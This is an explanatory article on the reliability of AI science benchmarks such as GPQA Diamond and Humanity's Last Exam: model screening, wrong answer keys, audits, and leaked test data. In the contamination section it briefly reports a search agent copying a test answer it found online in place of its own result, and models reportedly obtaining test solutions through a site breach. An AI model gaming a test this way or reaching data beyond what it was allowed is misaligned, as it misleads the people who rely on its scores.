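*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* also gives a second version of the multiple-choice rule, which requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions can conflict. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time. Text questions were tested on six models, so one right answer gives an average of 17%, and the question passes under both versions. Image questions were tested on only four models, so one right answer gives an average of 25%, and the question passes under only the first version.

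Screening has the same selection effect on models as filtering has on people. Writers tested each question on the screening models, and some models answered a few of the surviving questions correctly when retested. On the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and to guessing.

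Humanity's Last Exam could have been filtered further by running the models repeatedly and removing any question that one of them ever answered correctly, but its creators chose to leave such questions in. The paper also warns that small differences between scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. The scores were low partly by design, so they don't show how the models would have done on a fresh sample of expert questions.

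### How screening concentrates wrong keys

A wrong answer key helps a question pass model screening, because a model that answers correctly still appears to fail. Suppose that 5% of submissions have a wrong key and that all of these defeat the models, while only 10% of the sound submissions do. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 with wrong keys and 95 sound ones would pass. The share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to

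50 ÷ (50 + 95) = 34%.

Nothing about the writers has changed. The models have simply removed most of the sound questions and none of those with wrong keys.

The problem gets worse as models improve, because they get fewer sound questions wrong. Throughout the table, 5% of submissions have a wrong answer key before filtering.

| Sound questions that defeat the models | Wrong keys among the questions that pass |
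|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2% | 72% |

The assumption that every wrong key defeats the models is slightly too strong, because a model can make the same mistake as the writer, or pick the wrong key by chance in a multiple-choice question. But this changes the result only a little. If only 80% of the questions with wrong keys defeated the models, wrong keys would make up 30% of the questions that passed the filter, instead of 34%.

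Vague or incomplete questions are also more likely to pass the screening, since a model has to guess what the writer meant. The screening concentrates these flaws less strongly, because the model sometimes guesses correctly.

GPQA's outsider test only slightly raises the share of questions with wrong keys. If outsiders have a 25% chance of choosing the keyed answer when the key is wrong and a 34% chance of answering a sound question correctly, the test keeps 84% of the questions with wrong keys and 73% of the sound ones. An initial 5% share of wrong keys would rise to only about 6%. Outsiders are a weaker filter than a strong model, but they also remove fewer sound questions.

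At the rates assumed in the section on expert validation, one review after screening by an expert who has seen the key would reduce the share of wrong keys from 34% to 25%. Requiring two experts to match the key without seeing it would reduce the share to 4%. The more questions a project's models can answer, the more it needs experts who solve the remaining ones themselves.

HLE instead combined strict screening with quick reviews. At GPQA's pace, getting two blind expert answers for each of the 6,000 candidate questions would have taken 3,000 hours. Many HLE questions would have needed longer, and with over a hundred subjects, it would have been hard to find two suitable specialists for each question.

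### Using models to find suspicious questions

*SuperGPQA* treats a question as highly suspicious when several models choose the same option that the answer key marks as wrong, because the key itself may be wrong.

Software first applied simple rules to remove questions with missing answers, duplicate options, or wording too similar to another question's. Language models then looked for other faults, such as questions that depended on a missing image. They also flagged questions asking which option was "incorrect" or "most likely", because several options can easily fit such a description. A model also tried to solve each question and reported its confidence and whether essential information was missing.

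The builders selected suspicious questions using answers from seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen2.5-72B. Experts then solved these questions with unrestricted web access and revised them where necessary. In interviews afterwards, the experts said they had spent more than 30 minutes on each question.

Some of the rejected questions had faults that a specialist would notice immediately. One asked for the heat capacity of a piece of iron after it had warmed some water, but didn't give the mass of the iron. Another asked which statement about the movement of the digestive tract was incorrect, although several of the ten options were incorrect. A third asked two things about an electric field, but its options answered only one of them.

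Shared wrong answers are more informative in *SuperGPQA* than they would be in GPQA because *SuperGPQA* questions have more options, 9.67 on average. Suppose a project flags every question on which at least four of seven models choose the same wrong option. If the models guessed independently, this would flag about 2.5% of questions with ten options, but 21% of questions with four. With four options, a project would need more models or a stricter threshold to avoid wasting its experts' time.

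Models can agree on a wrong answer even when the key is right. In the invented DNA question, anyone who ignores the bisulfite treatment gets "two" instead of "three". If five models made this mistake, the question would look suspicious, although the key is right and the distractor works as intended. The models may also have learned the same error from an exercise website. *SuperGPQA* reports this as a suspected cause in many cases. An expert therefore has to solve the question before anyone changes the key.

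Because some annotators had relied on the same websites, a wrong solution could be in both the key and the models' training data. The models' answers would then match the wrong key, and the error would go unnoticed. A later stage might happen to remove some of these questions, because the builders also discarded questions that were too easy for the models.

This later stage is a mild form of model screening. It concentrates wrong keys much less than HLE's rule does because it removes only the easy questions. If 5% of the questions initially had wrong keys, and this stage removed 30% of the sound questions and none with wrong keys, the share with wrong keys would rise to 7%.

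HLE's organisers could have combined the two approaches with little extra work. Every submission had already gone to several models, so they could have looked for questions on which the models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong, then sent those to an expert first. This would work especially well for exact-answer questions, because models will rarely produce the same unusual number by chance.

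### Fairness to later models

Screening questions with a model puts that model at a disadvantage on the questions that remain. Suppose two equally able models each answer 20 out of 100 questions correctly, but only 10 of those questions are the same for both. If a project removes the questions that the first model answers correctly, 80 remain. The first model scores zero on them, while the second still answers 10 correctly and scores 12.5%. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the second model was much better at science.

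HLE reduced this problem by using models from three companies, but four of the six models for text questions came from OpenAI. The screening therefore removed more of the questions that only OpenAI's models could answer. FrontierScience probably has a similar bias against OpenAI's models.

The early HLE scores may show some of this effect. On text questions, o1 scored 7.8%, while o3-mini, a later OpenAI model that was not used in the screening, scored 13.4%. In mathematics, o1 scored 7.4% and o3-mini 18.6%. But o3-mini may simply have been better at mathematics, and Grok 2, which was also not used in the screening, scored 3.2%, less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These scores can't be used to separate a model's ability from the advantage of having missed the screening.

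Later models have this advantage too. When a new model improves on HLE, some of the gain may come from questions that earlier models could have answered on another attempt, or that exposed a weakness they all shared. Fixing one such weakness, for example in reading chemical diagrams, could raise a model's score more on HLE than on an ordinary chemistry exam.

Selecting questions by people's answers, as was done for Diamond's 198 questions, is fairer to AI companies because none of their models affects the choice. This makes early comparisons between models easier to interpret and is one of the main advantages of paying people to do the filtering.

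A filter based on outsiders has a drawback, because people and models find different things difficult. A language model is trained on material from every field, and the filter does not remove questions that such a model can answer. Vals AI no longer runs Diamond on new models because the scores are so close to the top. The three highest-scoring models in its results, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, are within 0.75 points of one another, a difference of one or two questions.

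Model screening keeps a set difficult for longer, but some of that difficulty may come from wrong answer keys. If 34% of the keys in an exact-answer set were wrong, a model that answered every other question correctly would score only 66%. A less able model that shared the writers' misconceptions could score higher on the questions with wrong keys.

Developers could use people's answers to decide which questions to keep in a new set, and models' answers to choose which ones experts should check again. They could then report models' scores separately for the questions that earlier models got wrong. This would give researchers a hard subset without hiding how models perform on the rest, though the models used to choose the subset would still be at a disadvantage on it.

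## Errors that survive validation

Both GPQA and HLE still contained flawed questions when researchers began using them to compare AI models. Published estimates of the share of flawed questions range from about 4% to 26% for GPQA Diamond, and from about 15% to 58% for HLE or parts of it. Much of this spread comes from auditors counting different kinds of flaw.

### Four kinds of flaw

The examples here are all invented. In the first, a writer asks for the pH of hydrochloric acid at a concentration of 10⁻⁸ moles per litre and marks 8 as correct. The usual formula gives 8, which would make the acid alkaline. The formula ignores the hydrogen ions from the water, and the real pH is just under 7. Two experts in a hurry could easily agree with the wrong answer.

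An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading. For example, the energy of hydrogen's first excited state is −3.4 electronvolts measured from a free electron at rest, or 10.2 electronvolts measured from the atom's lowest state. If a question asks for this energy and both numbers are among the options, the answer marked correct depends on which reference point the writer usually uses.

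Missing information is often harmless. The volume of a mole of ideal gas at 300 kelvin depends on the pressure, but if a question omits the pressure, most chemists would assume one atmosphere and answer about 24.6 litres.

A question can also have several right answers. This happens if the writer asks which amino acid carries a positive charge at neutral pH and offers both lysine and arginine.

These flaws affect scores differently. Someone who knows the chemistry will always miss the pH question, get the amino acid question right about half the time, and probably lose nothing on the gas question. So flaws in 10% of a set's questions don't lower a knowledgeable solver's score by ten points.

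Wrong keys seem to be less common than badly specified questions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). In the 15 science benchmarks, 69% of the problems the agent reported were in the instructions, and just over a quarter were in the evaluation, a category that includes wrong keys.

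The agent rated a problem as major if it made the task unsolvable, and as minor if someone with enough expertise could resolve it. It found major problems in 25.7% of the science tasks and only minor ones in another 16.8%. These results give a defect rate of about 26% or 43%, depending on whether minor problems, such as an unstated pressure, count as defects.

Even a sound question can be graded incorrectly. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* mentions formatting errors that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. HLE is more exposed to this than GPQA because most of its questions ask for an exact answer, and an AI model has to judge whether two expressions mean the same thing.

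### How many HLE questions are wrong?

FutureHouse noticed errors in HLE while testing one of its AI agents on the biology and chemistry questions. It estimated that 29% of the text-only questions in those fields, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, had answers that conflicted with published work. It released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, of questions that passed its checks.

An answer key can be right even when its explanation conflicts with the literature. According to the explanation for one disputed question, no snakefly, a small predatory insect, has ever been found in New Zealand, so there can be no record of one feeding on certain species. But an encyclopedia of insects reports that snakeflies were introduced there around 1900 and failed to establish themselves. The explanation is wrong, but the answer could still be right, because an insect that soon died out may never have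 been seen feeding.

"Humanity's Last Exam" reports expert disagreement of 15.4% for the public set as a whole and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions.

The 15.4% figure comes from the second of two audits, each of 200 questions. Experts from leading American research universities reviewed the questions, and the original authors could reply. In the first audit, the organisers looked for features that many of the imprecise questions shared, such as open-ended formats, answers that depended on rounding, and authors whose submissions had mostly been rejected. They removed or revised similar questions across the set, then audited a new sample to check for remaining errors.

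Drawing a new sample was the right choice, because rechecking the first 200 questions would mostly have measured repairs the organisers had already made. But a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The difference between 15.4% and 18% may be due to chance, although Phan and colleagues say that experts often disagree more about health and medicine.

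Even a 15% error rate is high for questions that had passed two rounds of review. But the reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, and the model screening had already raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys.

### One dissenter or a majority

The 18% figure for biology, chemistry and health rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues consider this rule close to FutureHouse's method.

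This effect can be large. Suppose 15% of questions are flawed, and each reviewer independently objects to 80% of the flawed questions and mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound ones.

| Reviewers per question | Flagged if anyone objects | Flagged if most object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% |

Under the one-dissenter rule, adding reviewers makes the set look worse, because each may object to a sound question. With three reviewers, 45% of the flagged questions are sound. The majority rule gives an estimate close to the true 15%, although it would miss many more flaws if the reviewers shared the writers' misconceptions.

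The fairest comparison with FutureHouse's 29% is therefore 25%, not 18%. The remaining four-point difference could easily come from chance or the different mix of subjects.

The true share of flawed biology and chemistry questions is probably closer to 18% than to 29%, because a single objection is weak evidence on questions this specialised. The 18% may be slightly low, though, because the question writers could defend their questions.

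### Repairing HLE

Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 HLE questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several AI models then made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts weighed the specialists' judgments and the models' attempts. A question passed only if its wording and answer both seemed sound and there was no serious risk of ambiguity.

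Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed this stage. The team went on to repair 1,143 more and left 689 as uncertain.

The 73% figure for HLE can include sound questions, so it is not the share of questions that are wrong. Ten of Zhai and colleagues' 19 defect categories concern only the explanation, which is not shown to models taking the test. These include redundant steps and overconfident wording. The team also repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle disputes objectively, so a good question about poetry could have ended up among the uncertain ones.

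The models' scores give a better idea of how many questions had errors that matter. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on *HLE-Verified* than on HLE. On questions with a faulty statement or answer, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the scores compare the same questions before and after repair, and the whole gain came from these faulty questions, they make up between

7 ÷ 40 = 18% and 10 ÷ 30 = 33%

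of the questions compared. This rough range includes FutureHouse's figure and sits slightly above HLE's official one.

The gain may overstate the number of errors, because models also suggested some of the repairs. If an expert replaces a correct key with the answer that most models gave, the models' scores rise even though the question is worse. Experts made the final decisions, but they had seen the models' answers.

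The eight attempts are also weak evidence that the key to a multiple-choice question is correct. A model guessing at random among five options would pick the keyed answer at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time, even if that answer was wrong.

In 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI issued their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update with corrections and new questions. These revisions are useful, but they mean that a score on "HLE" can refer to several different sets. A model that scores higher on HLE-Diamond than an older model did on the original may not be any better at science.

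### Audits of GPQA Diamond

The most thorough check of Diamond by named specialists was a by-product of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to provide correct and subtly flawed solutions to hard questions for experiments on how well people and models can find errors. Recchia and colleagues hired 20 specialists, 17 of whom had completed a PhD in a relevant field, to go through all 198 Diamond questions.

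GPT-4 rewrote each GPQA writer's explanation as numbered steps, and a specialist then accepted, revised or replaced the result. The team marked seven questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable because the specialist and the writer disagreed. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original expert validators had also doubted the answer. Of the other 191 solutions, the specialists were confident in 143 as drafted and revised or rewrote 45. For the remaining three, they confirmed only that the rewriting had added no new errors.

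The team also changed the answer options of 19 questions. It made most of these changes so that a specialist could write a convincing argument for a wrong answer, so the changed questions were not necessarily faulty.

The 3.5% estimate is probably too low, because the specialists saw the answer and an argument for it before judging the question. If specialists approve 60% of flawed questions under these conditions, as assumed in the section on expert validation, seven rejections would mean about 18 flawed questions, or 9% of the set. This assumes all seven rejections were justified.

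*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an audit by an independent researcher, is at the other extreme, putting Diamond's defect rate at 26% or more. The audit relied heavily on AI models. It seems to have started with questions that models repeatedly answered incorrectly, after which two models acted as judges, the researcher reviewed cases by hand, and Python programs recalculated some answers.

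Starting from the questions models get wrong is a reasonable way to find flawed ones, but a model that can't solve a hard question may also wrongly conclude that the question is broken. The published summary also gives inconsistent minimum error rates for HLE, 47% in one place and 58% in another, along with a figure of "33% overall". The researcher has released the code and logs, so specialists could check the individual verdicts, which would be more useful than the headline rate.

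When people checked 56 of the major problems that the agent reported in Wang and colleagues' audit, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. At the same 73% confirmation rate, the Diamond audit's 26% would fall to 19%. Automated audits also miss flaws. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of computer tasks, the agent found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently.

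The 26% probably matches a figure in GPQA's own results only by coincidence. On the extended set, 26% of expert answers disagreed with the key without an admitted mistake. Diamond excludes every question with such a disagreement, so its share of flawed questions should be well below the extended set's.

### The accuracy ceiling

David Rein has proposed using the rate at which experts agree with the answer key to estimate the accuracy ceiling of a question set that contains errors. On the extended set, that rate was 74% after correction. A rising score below 74% can reflect better knowledge of science, but some of the gain above it may come from guessing the writers' errors.

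The argument assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they match the wrong keys of the flawed ones. In practice, a model will match some wrong keys by luck long before it can answer all the sound questions, so the ceiling is a range over which scores gradually become harder to interpret.

Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions were sound, and guessed that the true share was close to the top of that range. He considered it reasonable to keep using Diamond to compare models that score above 74%.

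Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the highest current score as 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is about seven wrong answers out of 198. If the guess that 26% of the questions are flawed were right, about 51 would be flawed, and the model would have to match the answer key on at least 44 of those (86%), even if it answered every sound question correctly.

The table gives the same minimum for other shares of flawed questions. The last column shows the score of a model that answers every sound question correctly but matches only a quarter of the flawed keys, the rate expected from guessing.

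| Flawed questions in Diamond | Flawed keys a model must match to score 96.3% | Score if it matches a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 63% | 92.5% |
| 15% | 75% | 88.8% |
| 26% | 86% | 80.5% |

If a model can only guess on flawed questions, not much more than 5% of Diamond's questions can be flawed. But some flaws are harmless. A physicist could still identify the intended answer to GPQA's quantum computing question despite its errors, and a good model presumably could too. If half of the flaws were harmless and the model guessed on the rest, it would match the answer key on about 63% of the flawed questions. That would be consistent with 10% of the questions being flawed, close to the 9% estimated from the *FindTheFlaws* review.

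A 26% defect rate would need a different explanation. Either almost all of the defects are harmless, in which case the rate matters little for comparing models, or the model is predicting or remembering the writers' errors.

A model could plausibly predict an error. If it has read thousands of exercises in which students apply the simple pH formula, it might well choose 8 on the acid question, especially if "just under 7" isn't among the options. Rein points out that understanding other people's mistakes is a useful skill, but it isn't what people usually mean when they cite a GPQA score.

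The simplest explanation is that Diamond has fewer flaws than the January audit claims. Checking which questions the best models still miss would be a good test of this. If they were mostly the seven that Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable, Diamond could measure almost no further improvement. The number of missed questions is similar to the number marked unreliable, but they could be different questions.

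Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026. The top models' scores differ by only a question or two, so one could rank first because it makes more of the same mistakes as the question writers.

Artificial Analysis also repeats the common mistake of saying that PhD experts score 65% on Diamond's 198 questions. That figure comes from the extended set. Someone who used 65% as Diamond's ceiling would have stopped trusting the scores about 30 points too early.

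### A lower ceiling on HLE

If the 15.4% disagreement rate were the share of flawed questions, HLE's accuracy ceiling would be about 85%. Guessing is less likely to lift a model above this ceiling than above GPQA's, because most HLE questions are not multiple choice.

The ceiling may be much lower in some subjects. Ansari and colleagues' physics audit kept only 116 of the 202 text-only HLE physics questions. If nobody could match the keys of the other 86, a perfect physicist would score 57%. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), by a co-author of the audit, describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 47% on HLE physics. Under the same assumption, the model would have answered 82% of the usable questions correctly, although its raw score would suggest that it gets about half of graduate-level physics wrong.

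Some of the 86 discarded questions are probably answerable, so 82% is a best case. Still, even if the average for the whole set is 15%, there can be a subject in which the errors change the conclusion completely.

### Screening for suspicious questions

Having specialists solve every question again is expensive, so auditors want to start with the questions most likely to be flawed. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for these using only a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

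They start from an assumption that people already make when they summarise a model by its average score, namely that one number captures its ability. It follows mathematically that the chance of a correct answer has the form

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

which is known as the Rasch model. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it. One whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance.

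On every question, stronger models should be more likely to answer correctly, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. When stronger models do worse than weaker ones on a question, a wrong answer key is a likely reason.

Suppose ten strong models and ten weak ones answer the acid question, whose answer key is wrong. Nine of the strong models choose the true pH and are marked wrong, while one chooses the keyed answer. The weak models are mostly guessing, and three of them choose the keyed answer. The question then appears easier for weak models than for strong ones, and an auditor can see this without knowing any chemistry.

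Truong and colleagues measure the pattern in three ways. The first is the average correlation between success on a question and success on each of the others. The second, called scalability, compares these correlations with what chance alone would produce. The third is the correlation between success on the question and a model's total score. A low or negative value on any of these makes a question suspicious.

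The first test of the method used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which people had already marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The three measures found these questions faster than two simpler methods, one of which measured only how much the models' results varied. None of the three measures found all 88.

They then applied the method to nine benchmarks, including ones on medicine and the Thai language, and had experts inspect the questions that looked most suspicious. At best, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws the method missed. But the calculation takes about a minute for a thousand questions, so even a much lower success rate would save experts a lot of time.

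The assumption of a single ability is doubtful for a set like GPQA. A model that is unusually good at chemistry but poor at physics could make a sound question look suspicious. Running the calculation separately for each subject would help, but Diamond has only 198 questions.

If a question is saturated, meaning that every current model answers it correctly, the results contain no pattern to analyse, so an auditor would have to include older and weaker models. The method also fails when strong models have memorised a wrong key or learned to predict it. Success then rises with ability, as it does on a sound question, so the statistics can't detect the flaws that push scores above the ceiling.

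A simpler alternative is to look for agreement among strong models, as *SuperGPQA* did. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older collection of exam questions. The models' shared answer conflicted with the key on 69 questions, and the key was wrong on 63 of them.

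The hit rate is impressive, but the 63 wrong keys are only 1.2% of the questions. A manual review that Wang and colleagues cite found errors in 6.49% of MMLU. The two figures cover different selections of questions and different kinds of error, but they suggest that checking for agreement among models finds only a small share of the errors. It misses mistakes that the models share with the question writer, and probably also misses ambiguities that lead the models to different answers.

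The hit rate would probably also be lower on harder questions. Current models answer most MMLU questions correctly, so when their answers all differ from the key, the key is usually wrong. On a research-level HLE question, the models may all be making the same mistake.

Outside organisations have started doing some of this work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a benchmark auditing initiative at Epoch AI in October. An outside auditor has less reason than a question set's makers to defend the questions, but still has to find specialists who can answer them.

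A direct check of Diamond would be affordable. Two new experts could answer all 198 questions without seeing the key in about 100 hours if they worked at GPQA's original pace. This would cost around $10,000 at GPQA's pay rates. If a third specialist then solved the disputed questions and a sample of the undisputed ones, this would give a better estimate of Diamond's flaws than any audit so far. The experts would have to work without AI, because a model that has memorized the answer key would repeat its errors and hide them.

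## After release: leaked answers and models that outscore the experts

Developers train language models on web text, so a model may have trained on a public question set and its answer key before anyone tests it. More copies appear as papers and blogs quote questions and users upload the file again under other names. Even the Vals AI results page for GPQA Diamond prints a full sample question to show how Vals AI prompts the models. A model with a search tool can also find a copy during the test.

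### Answers in the training data

Leaks of this kind are older than GPQA. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched for the questions of six multiple-choice sets on the web and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. It found between 1% and 47% of the test questions, depending on the set. The leaks generally came with significantly higher scores on ARC and HellaSwag but made little difference on MMLU; a model may not remember the answer to a question in its training data.

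A model can also answer from memory without having seen the question. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that researchers took the search tools away from eleven models and gave them questions designed to test web search. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions on BrowseComp, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62% on a Chinese version. The models may have memorised some of the questions or learned the facts from ordinary web pages, and either would make the scores a poor measure of search ability. On GPQA, only memorised questions are a problem, because the set is supposed to test what a model knows about science.

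Changing a detail that alters the answer is one way to tell whether a model has memorised a question. If the student in the invented DNA question copies the bottom strand instead of the top one, the answer is four pieces instead of three. A model that can work through the biology should answer "four", while one that has memorised the original will probably still answer "three". However, an expert has to check every altered question.

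### Finding the answer during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three search agents from Perplexity on HLE and GPQA in May and June 2025 (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). They checked the pages the agents retrieved for copies of the test questions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of HLE questions and in 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions.

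In one HLE example, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy another user uploaded, and gave the copy's answer instead. One agent, Sonar Deep Research, scored about 20 points higher on HLE questions for which it had retrieved a copy than on the rest. To check whether those questions were just easier, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

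The effect on the total score is small. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, the overall score falls by

0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points.

That matters only when models are very close, as they now are at the top of GPQA Diamond.

The agents did about as well on GPQA with no search at all. Han and colleagues conclude that the models could answer most of the questions from their existing knowledge. But a model that had memorised the questions in training could also answer them without search, so this experiment can't rule out that kind of leak.

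Older exam sets leak much more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish search results that only point to a test set, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. They mainly tested Alibaba's agent, Tongyi Deep Research. It found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that exam-preparation sites often copy. In the largest group of these questions, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% when its search results only pointed to a test set or a site that hosts exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set.

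Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 HLE questions in medicine and related sciences. This figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 where no suspicious link appeared (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149, which could raise its score by at most 2 points. The rest of the difference must come from weaker clues, chance, or the 77 questions being harder.

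In July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a more serious case, in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test obtained solutions through a breach of Hugging Face.

### What the defences miss

A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that a set's makers put in its files. Developers can remove any document containing the string from their training data, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. The string doesn't keep a question out of training data if a developer doesn't filter for it or if someone has copied the question without it.

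Makers can also ask users not to post the questions, or require them to request access to the file. But Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can re-upload it publicly, deliberately or by accident. Researchers can also leak questions by publishing an agent's search logs.

Testers can block websites that host copies, but they won't know about every site. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before HLE's release, scores fell, which suggests that later pages had been helping. Turning off web access is more reliable, but a model can still use memorised answers, and the test doesn't show how well it works with the tools people normally give it.

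A private set is a stronger defence. Phan and colleagues held back some of HLE's questions to compare a model's scores on the public and private sets. A much higher public score would suggest the model had memorised some of the public questions. After the release, they received thousands of late submissions and used them to build a second private set of similar difficulty.

Comparing public and private scores only detects large leaks. If a model scores 74% on 500 private questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points. That is precise enough to detect memorisation that added 10 points to the public score, but not the half-point effect of search. Testing a commercial model also means sending the private questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. And outsiders can't check a private set for mistakes, whereas FutureHouse and others found errors in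 HLE because its questions were public.

Rolling replacement, as planned for HLE-Rolling, limits how long a leak matters, but each new question needs the same checks as the old ones. At GPQA's original rates, replacing the whole Diamond set would cost about $120,000 each time. The new questions might also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in scores might be due entirely to the questions.

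*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the test set from the experiment in The Decoder's article, uses questions that depend on recent information, which older models can't have learned. This suits a test of web search but would work badly for graduate chemistry, because most chemists would also be unable to answer a question that depends on a paper published last month.

None of these defences keeps a set difficult. A model that has learned the science will also answer the private questions and the replacements.

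### Retiring GPQA Diamond

When Vals AI archived GPQA Diamond as saturated, its results listed 26 models with scores above 90%.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks GPQA lasted well. On the organisation's podcast, Burnham argued that it was "only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its release. Some supposedly difficult maths tests were already saturated when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Burnham cites GPQA as a test that was worth the extra money and effort.

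In May 2026, Epoch AI declared the "familiar recipe" behind tests like GPQA obsolete. The recipe is text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within several hours. Epoch AI recommends dropping at least one of these features. The table lists its suggestions and what each would mean for a process like GPQA's.

| Feature to give up | Example from Epoch AI | Effect on a process like GPQA's |
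|---|---|---|
| Text only | Finding the step in an IKEA manual that first uses a given part (top models scored around 40%) | Experts and outsiders can check questions as before |
| Short tasks | A long run of card games, or writing a C compiler as good as the standard ones | Each check could take days or weeks |
| Easy grading | Trying to win a best paper award at a conference | The conference's judges replace the answer key |
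| Tasks that experts can do | Unsolved maths problems whose solutions a program can check | The program replaces the expert validators |

Adding images would change GPQA the least. A chemist could show a spectrum instead of describing it, and another chemist could still answer without seeing the answer key. But Epoch AI notes that AI is also improving quickly at visual reasoning, so images may not help for long.

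Unsolved problems aren't necessarily beyond AI either. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize. Solving such a problem at least produces an answer that is valuable in itself, unlike solving an exam question.

Epoch AI still sees a role for reasoning tests alongside complete practical tasks. When a capable model fails a practical task, it is often unclear why, and a separate reasoning test can help show whether poor reasoning was the cause. Even a saturated test can help rule out an explanation. If a model scores 95% on Diamond and then fails to plan an experiment, the reason is probably not a lack of textbook science knowledge.

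### When the model corrects the experts

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. Contributors often changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied. One physicist spent about a day adapting a calculation from five dimensions to four. Most of the final answers were numbers that would be hard to guess.

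OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web it got 46. The organisers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the contributors, they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. All of the disputed answers were right once the experts corrected those solutions.

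The one problem it missed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues say the intended solution involves some play on the terms in the question. An expert validator in GPQA's process might well have called the problem ambiguous.

For a model this strong, a mismatch with the answer key is weak evidence that the model made a mistake. As in the model-screening calculation, if 5% of the keys are wrong and the model misses only 2% of the questions with correct keys, wrong keys account for 72% of its mismatches.

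A strong model can therefore act as a cheap blind validator, but like a human expert, it won't catch an error it shares with the writer. Some of TheoPhysEval's contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Chandra and colleagues also say they can't rule out leaks through these tools.

The physicists could settle the disagreements because they could find their own errors when they rechecked their work. This is more difficult with harder problems. If the writer can't follow the model's argument and no program can check the answer, nobody can tell whether the writer or the model is right.

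In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) produced an answer key without having anyone solve the problems. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had an AI model insert one flaw into each, such as an unfair comparison between two methods. The test-taker sees the original and the tampered version and has to pick the sounder one. The key is correct as long as the change made the design worse, even if the original was imperfect.

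To check whether it did, people with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair. They knew that one design in each pair was flawed and saw the differences highlighted on screen, but they picked the original in only 123 cases (59%). They picked the tampered design in 73 and were undecided in 14.

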